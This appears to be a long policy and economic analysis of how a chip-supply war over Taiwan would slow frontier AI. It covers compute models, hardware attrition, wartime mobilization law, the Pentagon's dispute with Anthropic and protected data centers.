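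Whitfill and colleagues built their method for a commercial slowdown. They used OpenAI's spending forecasts from 2025, in which compute keeps growing, but more slowly from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029, and with the slowdown it would do so by 2033. Reaching 80% reliability on those tasks would be delayed by 7 years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slow years.

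They also checked what happens if progress depends on researchers as well as experiments. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, if compute stopped growing but OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the time horizon would grow at about a tenth of its old pace. In another check, they assumed that extra compute helps less at larger scales, as the flattening lines suggest it might. The delay in reaching week-long tasks at 50% success then rose from 2 years to 7.

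### If progress follows the amount of compute

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a different rule. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how long a pause in AI development could last before one country had too little time to respond to the other's cheating. Capability is an index $F$ that runs from 0, when AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It rises at the rate

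$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{1/2}$$

where $K$ is total compute and $x$ is the share used for research on capabilities. The factor $\phi(F)$ rises tenfold between the two milestones, because better models speed up the research.

Here the pace of research depends on how much compute researchers have, whether or not that amount is growing. Halving their compute multiplies the pace by $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, a cut of about 29%. Losing 90% of it cuts the pace by about 68%. If the amount of compute stays fixed, research continues and even accelerates as AI gets better at helping.

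Gan assumed the exponent of one half rather than estimating it from data. With an exponent of 1, halving compute would halve the pace of progress, while with an exponent of one quarter it would cut the pace by only 16%. But with any positive exponent, progress can continue on a fixed stock of compute. Gan's scenario also begins when AI already does most machine learning engineering, so it is a poor guide to a war that begins well before then.

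### Whether frozen compute means a halt

The two rules give similar estimates for a modest shortage but very different ones when deliveries stop. The table compares them, assuming peacetime growth of 3.3-fold a year.

| What happens to compute | Growth rule (Whitfill and colleagues) | Amount rule (Gan) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the stock lost, then normal growth | 7-month delay | Pace drops by 29% |
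| 90% of the stock lost, then normal growth | 23-month delay | Pace drops by 68% |
| Deliveries held at 15% of their prewar rate for a year | A seventh of the old pace | Pace 9% higher by the end of the year, instead of 82% |
| Deliveries stop | No progress | Progress continues |

The amount-rule figures compare research at the same level of capability. The 15% case might arise if a few fabs and packaging lines survived outside the war zone. Just before the war, deliveries are adding to the stock at a yearly rate of $\ln 3.3$, or 119% of its size. Holding them at 15% of that rate adds about 18% in a year, and

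$$\frac{\ln 1.18}{\ln 3.3} \approx 0.14$$

which is about a seventh.

The bottom row determines whether losing the fabs could halt frontier AI for two years, even with every data center intact. It could if progress needs growing compute, but if progress needs only a lot of compute, a halt would require developers to lose most of the chips they already have. Data from 2019 to 2025 can't show which is right, because both the amount of compute and its growth supported progress throughout those years. No frontier developer has had to work for two years with a fixed stock of compute.

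However, a sudden freeze would not stop progress even in Whitfill and colleagues' own equations. Their growth rule describes the pace that research settles into after compute has grown steadily for a while. In the underlying equation, algorithms improve as long as researchers can run experiments. Take $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both as 1, which is close to the ratio of 0.95 that they cite for OpenAI. With $E$ fixed, $A$ then rises by the same absolute amount each year:

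$$A(t) = A_0\,(1 + 1.19\,t)$$

with $t$ in years. After two years, algorithms would be 3.4 times as good as at the start. In peacetime, they would have been 11 times as good, and developers would also have had 11 times as much compute. Two years with frozen compute would therefore bring about 6 months' worth of peacetime progress, most of it in the first year. With deliveries at 15%, the first year alone would bring about 5 months' worth, not the 2 that the growth rule implies.

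Gan's formula gives a much more optimistic estimate. In Gan's scenario, getting from the first milestone to the second takes 18 months in peacetime, with compute doubling every 6 months. It would take about 32 months if compute were frozen from the start. Two years with frozen compute would produce roughly as much progress as 15 months of peacetime.

A reasonable guess is that two years without new chips would bring as much progress as 6 to 15 months normally do, if the installed chips kept working. That would be a severe slowdown but not a halt, because new models would still improve on the best prewar model.

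### Moving existing chips to frontier research

A developer can get more compute during a freeze by taking over chips that now do something else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If a developer's share rose from 10% to 40%, its compute would quadruple, and at the old growth rate it would regain

$$12 \cdot \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 3.3} \approx 14 \text{ months}$$

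That would offset about 14 months without deliveries. In Gan's formula, quadrupling the compute doubles the pace. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a 40% share at the end of 2025, so reaching 40% would probably take a merger and chips from other businesses. The chips exist, but whether a government would order this is a political question.

Developers could also serve fewer customers. Inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so moving all of that compute to research would double the research compute, which is worth another 7 months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that, at full speed, uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. By Gan's formula, moving the customers' share to capability research would raise the pace by 38%. A freeze would then stretch the 18-month scenario to about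 23 months instead of 32.

Giving up customers would be expensive. An analysis from May 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than supply. In a war, armies and arms factories would compete for that output too.

Developers could also change how they divide their research compute. The final training run took about 10% of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, so spending half the budget on one run would make it about five times as large. Frontier training runs have grown fivefold a year, so this would match a year's growth. But it would also cut the budget for experiments nearly in half, making the run more likely to use poor data or settings.

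Each of these gains happens only once. A developer that has already taken over the chips and turned away its customers has no more computing power to reallocate in the second or third year.

### How long the chips would last

A frozen stock would gradually shrink as chips failed. Cloud companies usually write off servers over five or six years, but that estimate allows for newer chips making old ones uncompetitive. With no newer chips to buy, owners would keep the old ones as long as they worked. Yandex, for instance, was still relying on A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

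Meta has published useful figures on failures. In 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times. If each fault had permanently destroyed a chip, the annual loss would have been

$$\frac{220}{16{,}384} \times \frac{365}{54} \approx 9\%$$

The real loss is probably lower, since engineers can fix some faults with a restart or repair. If 9% of the chips were lost each year, 83% would still work after two years and 62% after five. At 5%, the figures would be 90% and 77%.

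Wear would therefore do little harm in the first two years, because in Gan's formula a 17% loss of compute lowers the pace by 9%. Wear would matter more if chip deliveries had fallen to 15% of their prewar rate. New chips would then add 18% to compute each year, and failures of 9% a year would cancel half of that gain.

Most chips would also be fairly new when the war began. The stock of computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, so about 70% of it is less than a year old. But because those chips would be of similar age, failures could rise sharply after several years. Repairs could become a problem sooner, because power supplies, cooling pumps and network equipment also break, and many of the spare parts come from Asia. Owners would probably dismantle some servers to keep others running.

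### Better methods from the same chips

Improved methods could make up for some of the missing chips. Researchers usually measure this improvement by how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Their estimates vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5-fold from their time-horizon data. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, about 60-fold.

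If methods improve by a factor $a$ each year and compute by 3.3, methods account for this share of the growth in effective compute:

$$\frac{\ln a}{\ln a + \ln 3.3}$$

If methods kept improving at the same rate with compute frozen, this would also be the share of the old pace that remained.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from methods | Pace left if the gain continued |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 28% |
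| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 51% |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 66% |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 77% |

These percentages are probably too high, because some of the past gains depended on growing compute. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design in small experiments, but 26 times less in experiments 30 times larger. Developers could gain more from the same invention by scaling up, which a freeze would prevent. But Ho warns that these experiments were tiny, and that applying their results to large models means extrapolating by five orders of magnitude.

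In the worst case, better algorithms would eventually stop helping unless compute also grew. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability is $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. If $T$ is fixed, capability can never exceed $T^2$, however good the algorithms become.

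But Cunningham and colleagues also explain why a long shortage might delay progress less than past data suggest. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If they expected a shortage, they would look for methods that get more from small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Chinese developers have had more practice at this than American ones because export controls have limited their access to chips for years.

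Gains from better data may depend less on scale. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the measured progress, and notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's output, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the training compute.

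Distillation is better for catching up than for advancing, since it needs a strong model to copy. MIRI's estimate likewise measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, so it is a better guide to recovery than to progress at the frontier. If that requirement falls 60-fold a year, a developer left with a tenth of its compute could match its prewar model after about 7 months of better methods. If it falls 3.5-fold a year, the developer would need about 22 months. In either case, improving on the prewar frontier would take further progress.

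### Whether AI researchers could replace missing chips

AI now does a good deal of AI research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex added very-high-effort code on about 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day that quarter as in 2024. Lines of code are a crude measure of research, but the trend is clearly upward.

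Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this could keep progress accelerating without more chips or people. They estimate that each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points by which Claude had improved since early 2025, that comes to

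$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

per point. This is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit. Below the threshold, AI research on a fixed set of chips would slow down over time, but it wouldn't stop. They also expect the benefit per point to be rising, so a war that began in a few years might find AI above the threshold.

Unlike human researchers, AI agents need chips to think about experiments as well as to run them. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In peacetime, it can buy more chips for these agents, but during a freeze it would have to take them from experiments or customers.

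More agents may not help much if they can't run enough experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labor can replace compute, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution from how the companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. An elasticity above 1 means labor can replace compute fairly easily, and 0 means it cannot replace it at all.

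If researchers need raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 2.58, so extra labor could make up for missing chips. If researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and extra labor would be useless without more experiments. The data can't show which case is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, which conflicts with OpenAI's spending in 2024.

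A freeze in computing power would slow research less than the pessimistic estimate seems to imply. In peacetime, experiments near the frontier need more and more computing power because the biggest models keep growing. If a war stopped that growth, the same chips could run the same number of these experiments every year. Research would continue at the pace those experiments allowed, but adding AI researchers would not speed it up.

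*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress, but leaves this out of its model of AI-run research. A METR test, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, suggests that agents soon run out of easy improvements. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Human contributors could still make training 1% faster for about $2,500 of labor. During a chip shortage, AI would probably help most by choosing which experiments to run on the remaining compute, since that saves chips as well as labor.

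## Whether governments would keep AI development going

Developers could offset much of a chip shortage by taking over chips that now serve advertisers, cloud customers and chatbot users, but a transfer on that scale would probably need a government order. The argument that development would continue depends on the assumption that governments would issue this order because they would see frontier AI as decisive.

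### Three uses for the same chips

Even a government that saw AI as decisive would have to divide its chips between running existing models, adapting them for military use and training better ones. The Pentagon has already used an existing model, Anthropic's Claude, to support operations in the war in Iran, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Adapting a model means training it further on military tasks and secret data, or fitting it into a command or intelligence system. This usually takes far less compute than training a new frontier model, but it needs some of the same engineers.

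Clancy and Naugle propose measuring a country's AI power partly by its compute for running AI agents and partly by how many of the newest frontier models it has. A government that looked only at the compute could move chips from research to running agents and think it had become stronger.

Whether training is worth it depends heavily on how long the war lasts. Suppose commanders expect $L$ more months of fighting. They set aside a share $x$ of their compute for $\tau$ months to train a model that is $b$ times as useful as the old one, and then run it on every chip. The training pays off before the war ends if

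$$(b - 1)(L - \tau) > x\,\tau$$

The left side is the gain from the better model over the rest of the war, and the right side is the use of the old model that commanders gave up. If training takes half the compute for six months, the new model has to be this much better:

| Expected length of the war | Improvement needed |
|---|---|
| 6 months or less | Training never pays off |
| 8 months | 150% |
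| 12 months | 50% |
| 24 months | 17% |

A government has good reason to stop training AI models if it expects a short war, and to continue if it expects a long one. Governments often misjudge how long a war will last. In 1914, many leaders expected to win within months.

The competition for chips may also be milder than the formula implies, because an army's staff would not need many of them. OpenAI served about a billion users in 2025 with at most 850,000 H100-equivalents. The US Defense Department has about two million active-duty troops and civilian employees. If each used AI 100 times as heavily as an ordinary OpenAI user, they would need

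$$\frac{2 \text{ million} \times 100}{1 \text{ billion}} \times 850{,}000 = 170{,}000 \text{ H100-equivalents}$$

which is about 0.6% of American compute. Automated uses could take far more. Agents that attack and defend computer networks, or that examine every new satellite image, could use almost any number of chips. Even then, a government could cut off ordinary customers before it touched research.

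### What governments paid for in the Second World War

In July 1941, Britain's MAUD Committee reported that a uranium bomb was possible and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. President Roosevelt approved a large American effort that October. The US Army took it over in 1942 as the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. The project tested the first bomb in July 1945, much later than the British had hoped. Germany had already surrendered by then, but Japan was still fighting.

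Germany had started its own research early. Albert Speer, its armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he dropped the bomb project in autumn 1942 after physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years. The British and German governments had both asked their scientists whether a bomb would come in time, and received different answers.

The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, concentrated on work that could help while World War II was still being fought. It paid for radar, fuzes that detonated shells near their targets, and research on mass-producing penicillin.

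The US Army began funding ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, in June 1943 because it needed firing tables for its guns and engineers promised the machine by a date it found acceptable. Computing experts in Vannevar Bush's organization doubted the design, but the Army kept paying as the completion date slipped. The University of Pennsylvania finished ENIAC in late 1945, after the war, for about $487,000, several times the original estimate. Its first big job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

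Konrad Zuse completed the Z3, the first working programmable computer, in Berlin in 1941 with modest support from an aviation research institute. His colleague Helmut Schreyer then proposed a much faster electronic machine with about 2,000 vacuum tubes. By Zuse's later account, officials turned it down because it would take two years and they expected to win the war before then. Zuse did get support for special-purpose machines that helped a manufacturer correct the wings of glide bombs, which the air force could use at once. An Allied bombing raid destroyed the Z3 in 1943.

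In all these cases, governments funded research when they believed it would produce something useful before the war ended. This is only a rough rule, because these projects are famous and historians know less about the ones that officials rejected. Projects that promise results in time can still waste money. Germany spent enormous sums on the V-2 rocket, which did little for its war effort.

### Whether frontier AI would meet the same test

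If frontier AI developers could keep working as they do in peacetime, they could easily deliver results before the end of any war expected to last more than a year. They can improve on their models within months, while the atomic bomb took four years from the MAUD report to the first test.

A war over Taiwan would weaken the case for training new models. If two years without new chips brought only 6 to 15 months' worth of normal progress, an improvement that usually takes six months would take between 10 months and two years. If half the compute went to training during a two-year war, a model that took 10 months would have to be 36% better to make up for the compute used to train it. A model that took two years would come too late. A chip shortage could therefore lead commanders to give up on training just when research depended most on their support. But unlike a half-built bomb, a half-finished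 research program can still be useful, because developers could deliver somewhat better models along the way.

Frontier AI also depends less on government support than the atomic bomb did. No company would have built a bomb in 1941 without public money, but today's AI developers already have customers, investors and chips, so they could continue even if the government took little interest. The greater danger to frontier AI is that a government might take the chips and engineers for something else.

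### What wartime research left behind

Two lines of economic research on the Second World War seem to disagree about whether mobilization helps technology. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied over half a billion dollars in contracts from the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) and the inventions that came from them. The money was highly concentrated, with MIT alone receiving about $117 million, more than a fifth of the total.

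Gross and Sampat divided American patents into clusters, each covering one technology in one county. They compared clusters where the OSRD had funded a larger share of wartime patents with those where it had funded a smaller share, before and after the war. The heavily funded clusters pulled ahead after the war, stayed ahead until at least 1970, and gained more high-tech firms and jobs. This comparison can't show how much the program added to American invention as a whole, because some clusters may have grown by attracting inventors from others. But Gross and Sampat also found a lasting shift in American invention overall toward the technologies the OSRD had funded.

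The economic historian Alexander Field, in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), is much less impressed by the wartime economy. Field measures total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. Its growth is what remains of output growth after subtracting the growth of both inputs:

$$g_{\text{TFP}} = g_Y - \alpha\,g_K - (1 - \alpha)\,g_L$$

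Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labor and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. If a factory doubled its output by using 2.2 times as much labor and capital, its productivity would fall by about 9%. Field finds that productivity in American manufacturing fell during the war and was still lower in 1948 than in 1941.

Field points out that manufacturers had to convert their plants, train new workers and cope with shortages, which led them to hoard materials. Much of what they learned about making weapons was also of little use once the orders stopped. Some factories still improved very quickly, and shipyards cut the average time to build a Liberty cargo ship from about 230 days to 42.

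The two findings are compatible. The OSRD's money helped a few favored areas of research, while Field measures how efficiently all of manufacturing worked. AI would probably do well if a government favored it in this way. Even then, the makers of its chips, transformers and cooling equipment could suffer the same disruptions that American factories did in the 1940s.

### The Defense Production Act

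The American government's main legal tool is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of power under the law. Agencies regularly issue priority orders, which put the government first in line for a product that a company already sells. The president can also make companies accept new contracts, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" among users. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has rarely used it since.

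For a wartime AI project, an order for computing time would be the easiest to defend. Cloud companies already rent out chips, so the government could ask to be served first. Reassigning chips that Meta or Google uses for its own advertising would probably require the allocation power, which is worded very broadly but has hardly been tested in court.

An order to train a new model would be harder to defend than an order to run an existing one. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, doubts that the DPA clearly lets the government make a company supply something it doesn't normally supply. The regulations also let companies refuse such orders unless the Commerce Department overrules them. The government could reply that the DPA's definition of services includes developing critical technology. If courts agreed with Baker, the DPA would be more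 useful for running and perhaps adapting existing models than for building new ones.

The act also excludes contracts of employment, according to govinfo's *Priority in contracts and orders*. So the president can order a company to give up its servers but can't use this power to make its researchers stay.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must also find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A pending bill, which a House committee approved 41 to 0, would require a declared emergency or natural disaster as well. The president could easily declare an emergency in a major war, so the bill would matter more in the tense months beforehand.

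Most of these powers are also temporary. The president signed a stopgap law on September 2 that extended many expiring programs, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) set the DPA's new expiry date at December 11, 2026. Congress usually renews the act, but Taxpayers for Common Sense lists two recent lapses, one from October 1990 to August 1991. The United States fought the Gulf War during that lapse, using other laws to give military orders priority.

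### China's powers

China's government has wider powers over property and people. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the state can requisition civilian property, with compensation, once the standing committee of the national legislature orders mobilization. It can then also call on men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for defense service. These powers could cover AI researchers as well as their servers.

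Chinese officials may not need to use the law. The Communist Party has committees inside large companies, and state bodies own small stakes with special rights in parts of Alibaba and Tencent. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States.

But China has far fewer chips to direct, and ordering people to work on a project doesn't make it succeed. Wuhan Hongxin, a chip factory backed by local government and planned to cost nearly $20 billion, failed around 2020 without making any commercial chips. If Beijing pooled its companies' compute, it would gain a larger cluster for one project but lose some of the competition that has helped those companies stay close to the American leaders.

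### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest evidence of how the American government treats a frontier developer in wartime is its dispute with Anthropic. The company had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

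On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act if Anthropic did not give in by that Friday. AP reported that some experts thought such a use would be unprecedented. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by Friday. The administration instead announced that it would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. The United States attacked Iran the next day.

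In March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their defense work. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two earlier threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the other that the military could not do without it.

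Anthropic sued over both designations, and the results so far differ:

| Law | Latest ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3252, on defense contracts | A California judge struck down the designation on August 27 | The law concerns sabotage by adversaries, and the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's free speech rights |
| FASCSA, on federal supply chains | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25 | A supplier can "manipulate" a product under this law without bad intent |

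In April, the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend the designation while the case continued. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the judges were reluctant to manage how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict." In a much larger war, courts would probably defer to the government at least as much.

The September ruling also concerned Anthropic's control over training. The majority noted that Anthropic could build its restrictions into the model, so a defense system that relied on Claude might fail to act when needed (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not American companies that openly limit their products. Anthropic asked for a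 rehearing on October 13 (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*), and on November 18 the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The ruling remains in force in the meantime.

The Pentagon argued with Anthropic over how it could use an existing model and did not press the company to train a better one sooner. It was willing to lose access to one of the leading models rather than accept limits on how it used it. It could take that position partly because other developers had reportedly accepted its terms. If one company's model had been far ahead during a war with China, officials might have compromised or tried to take control of the company.

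Anthropic kept developing AI despite the dispute. It released one of the world's two leading models in November and went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The Pentagon contract was worth only about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. An order to hand over its chips would have done far more damage than losing the Pentagon as a customer.

### Whether leaders would see AI as decisive

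*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays on how governments might react to very advanced AI. One contributor, the political scientist Karl Mueller, argues that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do, even if they are wrong. Their beliefs could therefore help or hurt AI development. Leaders might give their own developers everything they asked for if they thought a rival was close to a decisive breakthrough, but they would not if they thought of AI as a faster way to write reports.

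James Fearon, another contributor, shares Goldstein and Salib's doubt that even very advanced AI would let a country safely invade a nuclear power. A government that shared this doubt would have less reason to give up other weapons for a better model. Most wars also stay limited, with governments committing only part of their resources. The United States lost in Afghanistan despite an immense technological advantage because it was unwilling to fight indefinitely.

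Current spending suggests that officials are already paying attention to AI but giving weapons priority. In June 2026, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act (DPA) to deal with bottlenecks in munitions production. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* cites an estimate that the United States may have used more than half of its stock of four critical munitions in Iran. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $47 billion for munitions and $53.6 billion for drones in one part of the budget alone, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The Pentagon separately requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funds, including billions for chemicals, minerals and missiles.

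But missiles and AI mostly need different things. An army short of rockets needs explosives, motors and machinists, and Nvidia chips can't replace them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned capital spending for 2026 of about 15 times the $47 billion for munitions. Putting munitions first would therefore slow AI mainly through competition for electricity, grid transformers and loans.

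### Secrecy and state control

If a government took over frontier AI, it might slow the work by making it secret. Daniel Gross, in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), studied more than 11,000 American patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The orders kept sensitive technology hidden, but they also reduced later invention that built on it, and companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields. Britain kept its Colossus code-breaking computers secret until the 1970s, so other engineers could not openly build on their design.

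Secrecy can also cause trouble inside a project. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled visiting the Manhattan Project's uranium plant at Oak Ridge, where staff were storing material dangerously because nobody had told them enough about how a chain reaction starts. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, handled secrecy better because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, let them discuss the whole problem with one another while keeping it from outsiders.

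Frontier developers already publish little, so losing researchers might hurt them more than limits on publishing. Security rules could exclude foreign-born researchers, and others might refuse military work. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a protest against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage, and the company let the contract expire. An attack on their own country could change many researchers' minds, as it did for physicists in the 1940s. If it didn't, the Defense Production Act would not let the government force them to keep working.

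A government could avoid some of these problems by leaving the companies in charge and giving them priority for chips and power. This would keep experienced teams together and let competing groups try different methods. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. The government could still require the companies to run models for the military and protect their work from spies.

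## Running AI in protected facilities

A government could move some frontier AI into protected facilities so that it survives a war. The UAE is rethinking how to build one of the world's largest AI campuses, and the United States wants high-security data centers for its military and intelligence agencies. But a site designed to keep out spies may offer no protection against missiles, and the sites that best resist missiles are small compared with frontier campuses.

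### What "secure" can mean

Some data centers are secure in the sense that they protect models from theft. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for sites that could stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a trained model. Engineers would divide the system into isolated parts, use devices that let data flow in only one direction, and check critical components with mathematical proofs, but these measures would not protect a site from bombs.

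Other sites have thick concrete, rock or air defenses that help them resist physical attack, but their chips may still be vulnerable to hackers. A company that rents servers in an old mine to customers over the internet faces much the same hacking risks as one whose servers are in a warehouse.

"Secure" can also mean that a government controls the site and decides who uses it. Owning the land doesn't guarantee that control. The US Energy Department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a data center at a government-owned uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). In a war, the government would still need a contract or a legal order to use Brookfield's chips. China Telecom, by contrast, belongs to the Chinese state and has trained large models on Huawei chips, but nothing suggests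 that it did so in a fortified building.

### The UAE redesign

In May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The campus's first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, the $30 billion data center for OpenAI that Iran threatened to destroy. At full size, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country currently does (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

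The original plan put everything on one site of 26 square kilometers. On September 11, 2026, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported that officials had begun reconsidering this soon after Iran's first strikes on the Gulf. Four unnamed sources said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were also considering:

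- interceptors for drones and missiles, and equipment to jam drones
- blast-resistant concrete
- extra backup power and cooling
- underground buildings, with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains

Reuters could not find out how close the plan was to final or how the changes would affect its cost and schedule. G42 replied that work was going ahead as planned but that the details were "subject to continuous review." Both accounts can be true, because two of Reuters' sources expected the first phase to continue where it is, with some added protection. The redesign therefore mostly concerns the other 4 gigawatts, which nobody has built yet.

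The first phase has gone well for a project in a war zone. By August, workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment inside. Khazna, the G42 company building them, had moved hundreds of pieces of equipment to the site before the war disrupted shipping, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, Khazna still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts by the end of the year, but the plan to disperse the rest was not final, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). That month, the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened countries that give money, land or energy to AI companies helping Iran's enemies.

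In November, OpenAI signed agreements to supply its models to Abu Dhabi's government and national oil company. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* reports that the models will run on chips inside the UAE. A dispersed network can handle running models (inference) more easily than training them.

### What hardening and air defense can do

Basic hardening, meaning walls and protection for servers, adds only about 5 to 7% to the cost of a data center, according to an estimate in Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues' *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. The estimate comes from a company that sells blast-proof panels, so it may be low. An ordinary data center in the UAE costs about $11 million per megawatt, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026). At that price, basic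 hardening for one gigawatt would cost $550 million to $770 million, about 2% of the cost of Stargate UAE.

Air defenses reduce the number of hits, while hardening reduces the damage from each one. If $n$ weapons reach the area, the defenses stop a fraction $d$ of them, and each hit does damage $h$, the expected damage is

$$n\,(1 - d)\,h$$

Defenses that stop 90% of the weapons would cut the expected damage to a tenth, and adding hardening that halved the damage from each hit would cut it to a twentieth. But interceptors are expensive, and armies also want them for cities and air bases. Dispersal makes the shortage of interceptors worse by adding places to defend.

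Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told EnterpriseAM that much of this protection costs so much that building in the Gulf may not make economic sense. He opposed American data centers there even before the war. EnterpriseAM also mentions the cheaper option of keeping spare parts on hand so that a damaged site can restart sooner. In September, six months after the first strikes, Amazon was still replacing its damaged infrastructure in the UAE.

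### What the United States has planned and built

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* called for military and intelligence data centers secure enough to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors." The plan gave no sites, capacities or dates. It called for technical standards, more classified computing and federal land for data centers in general.

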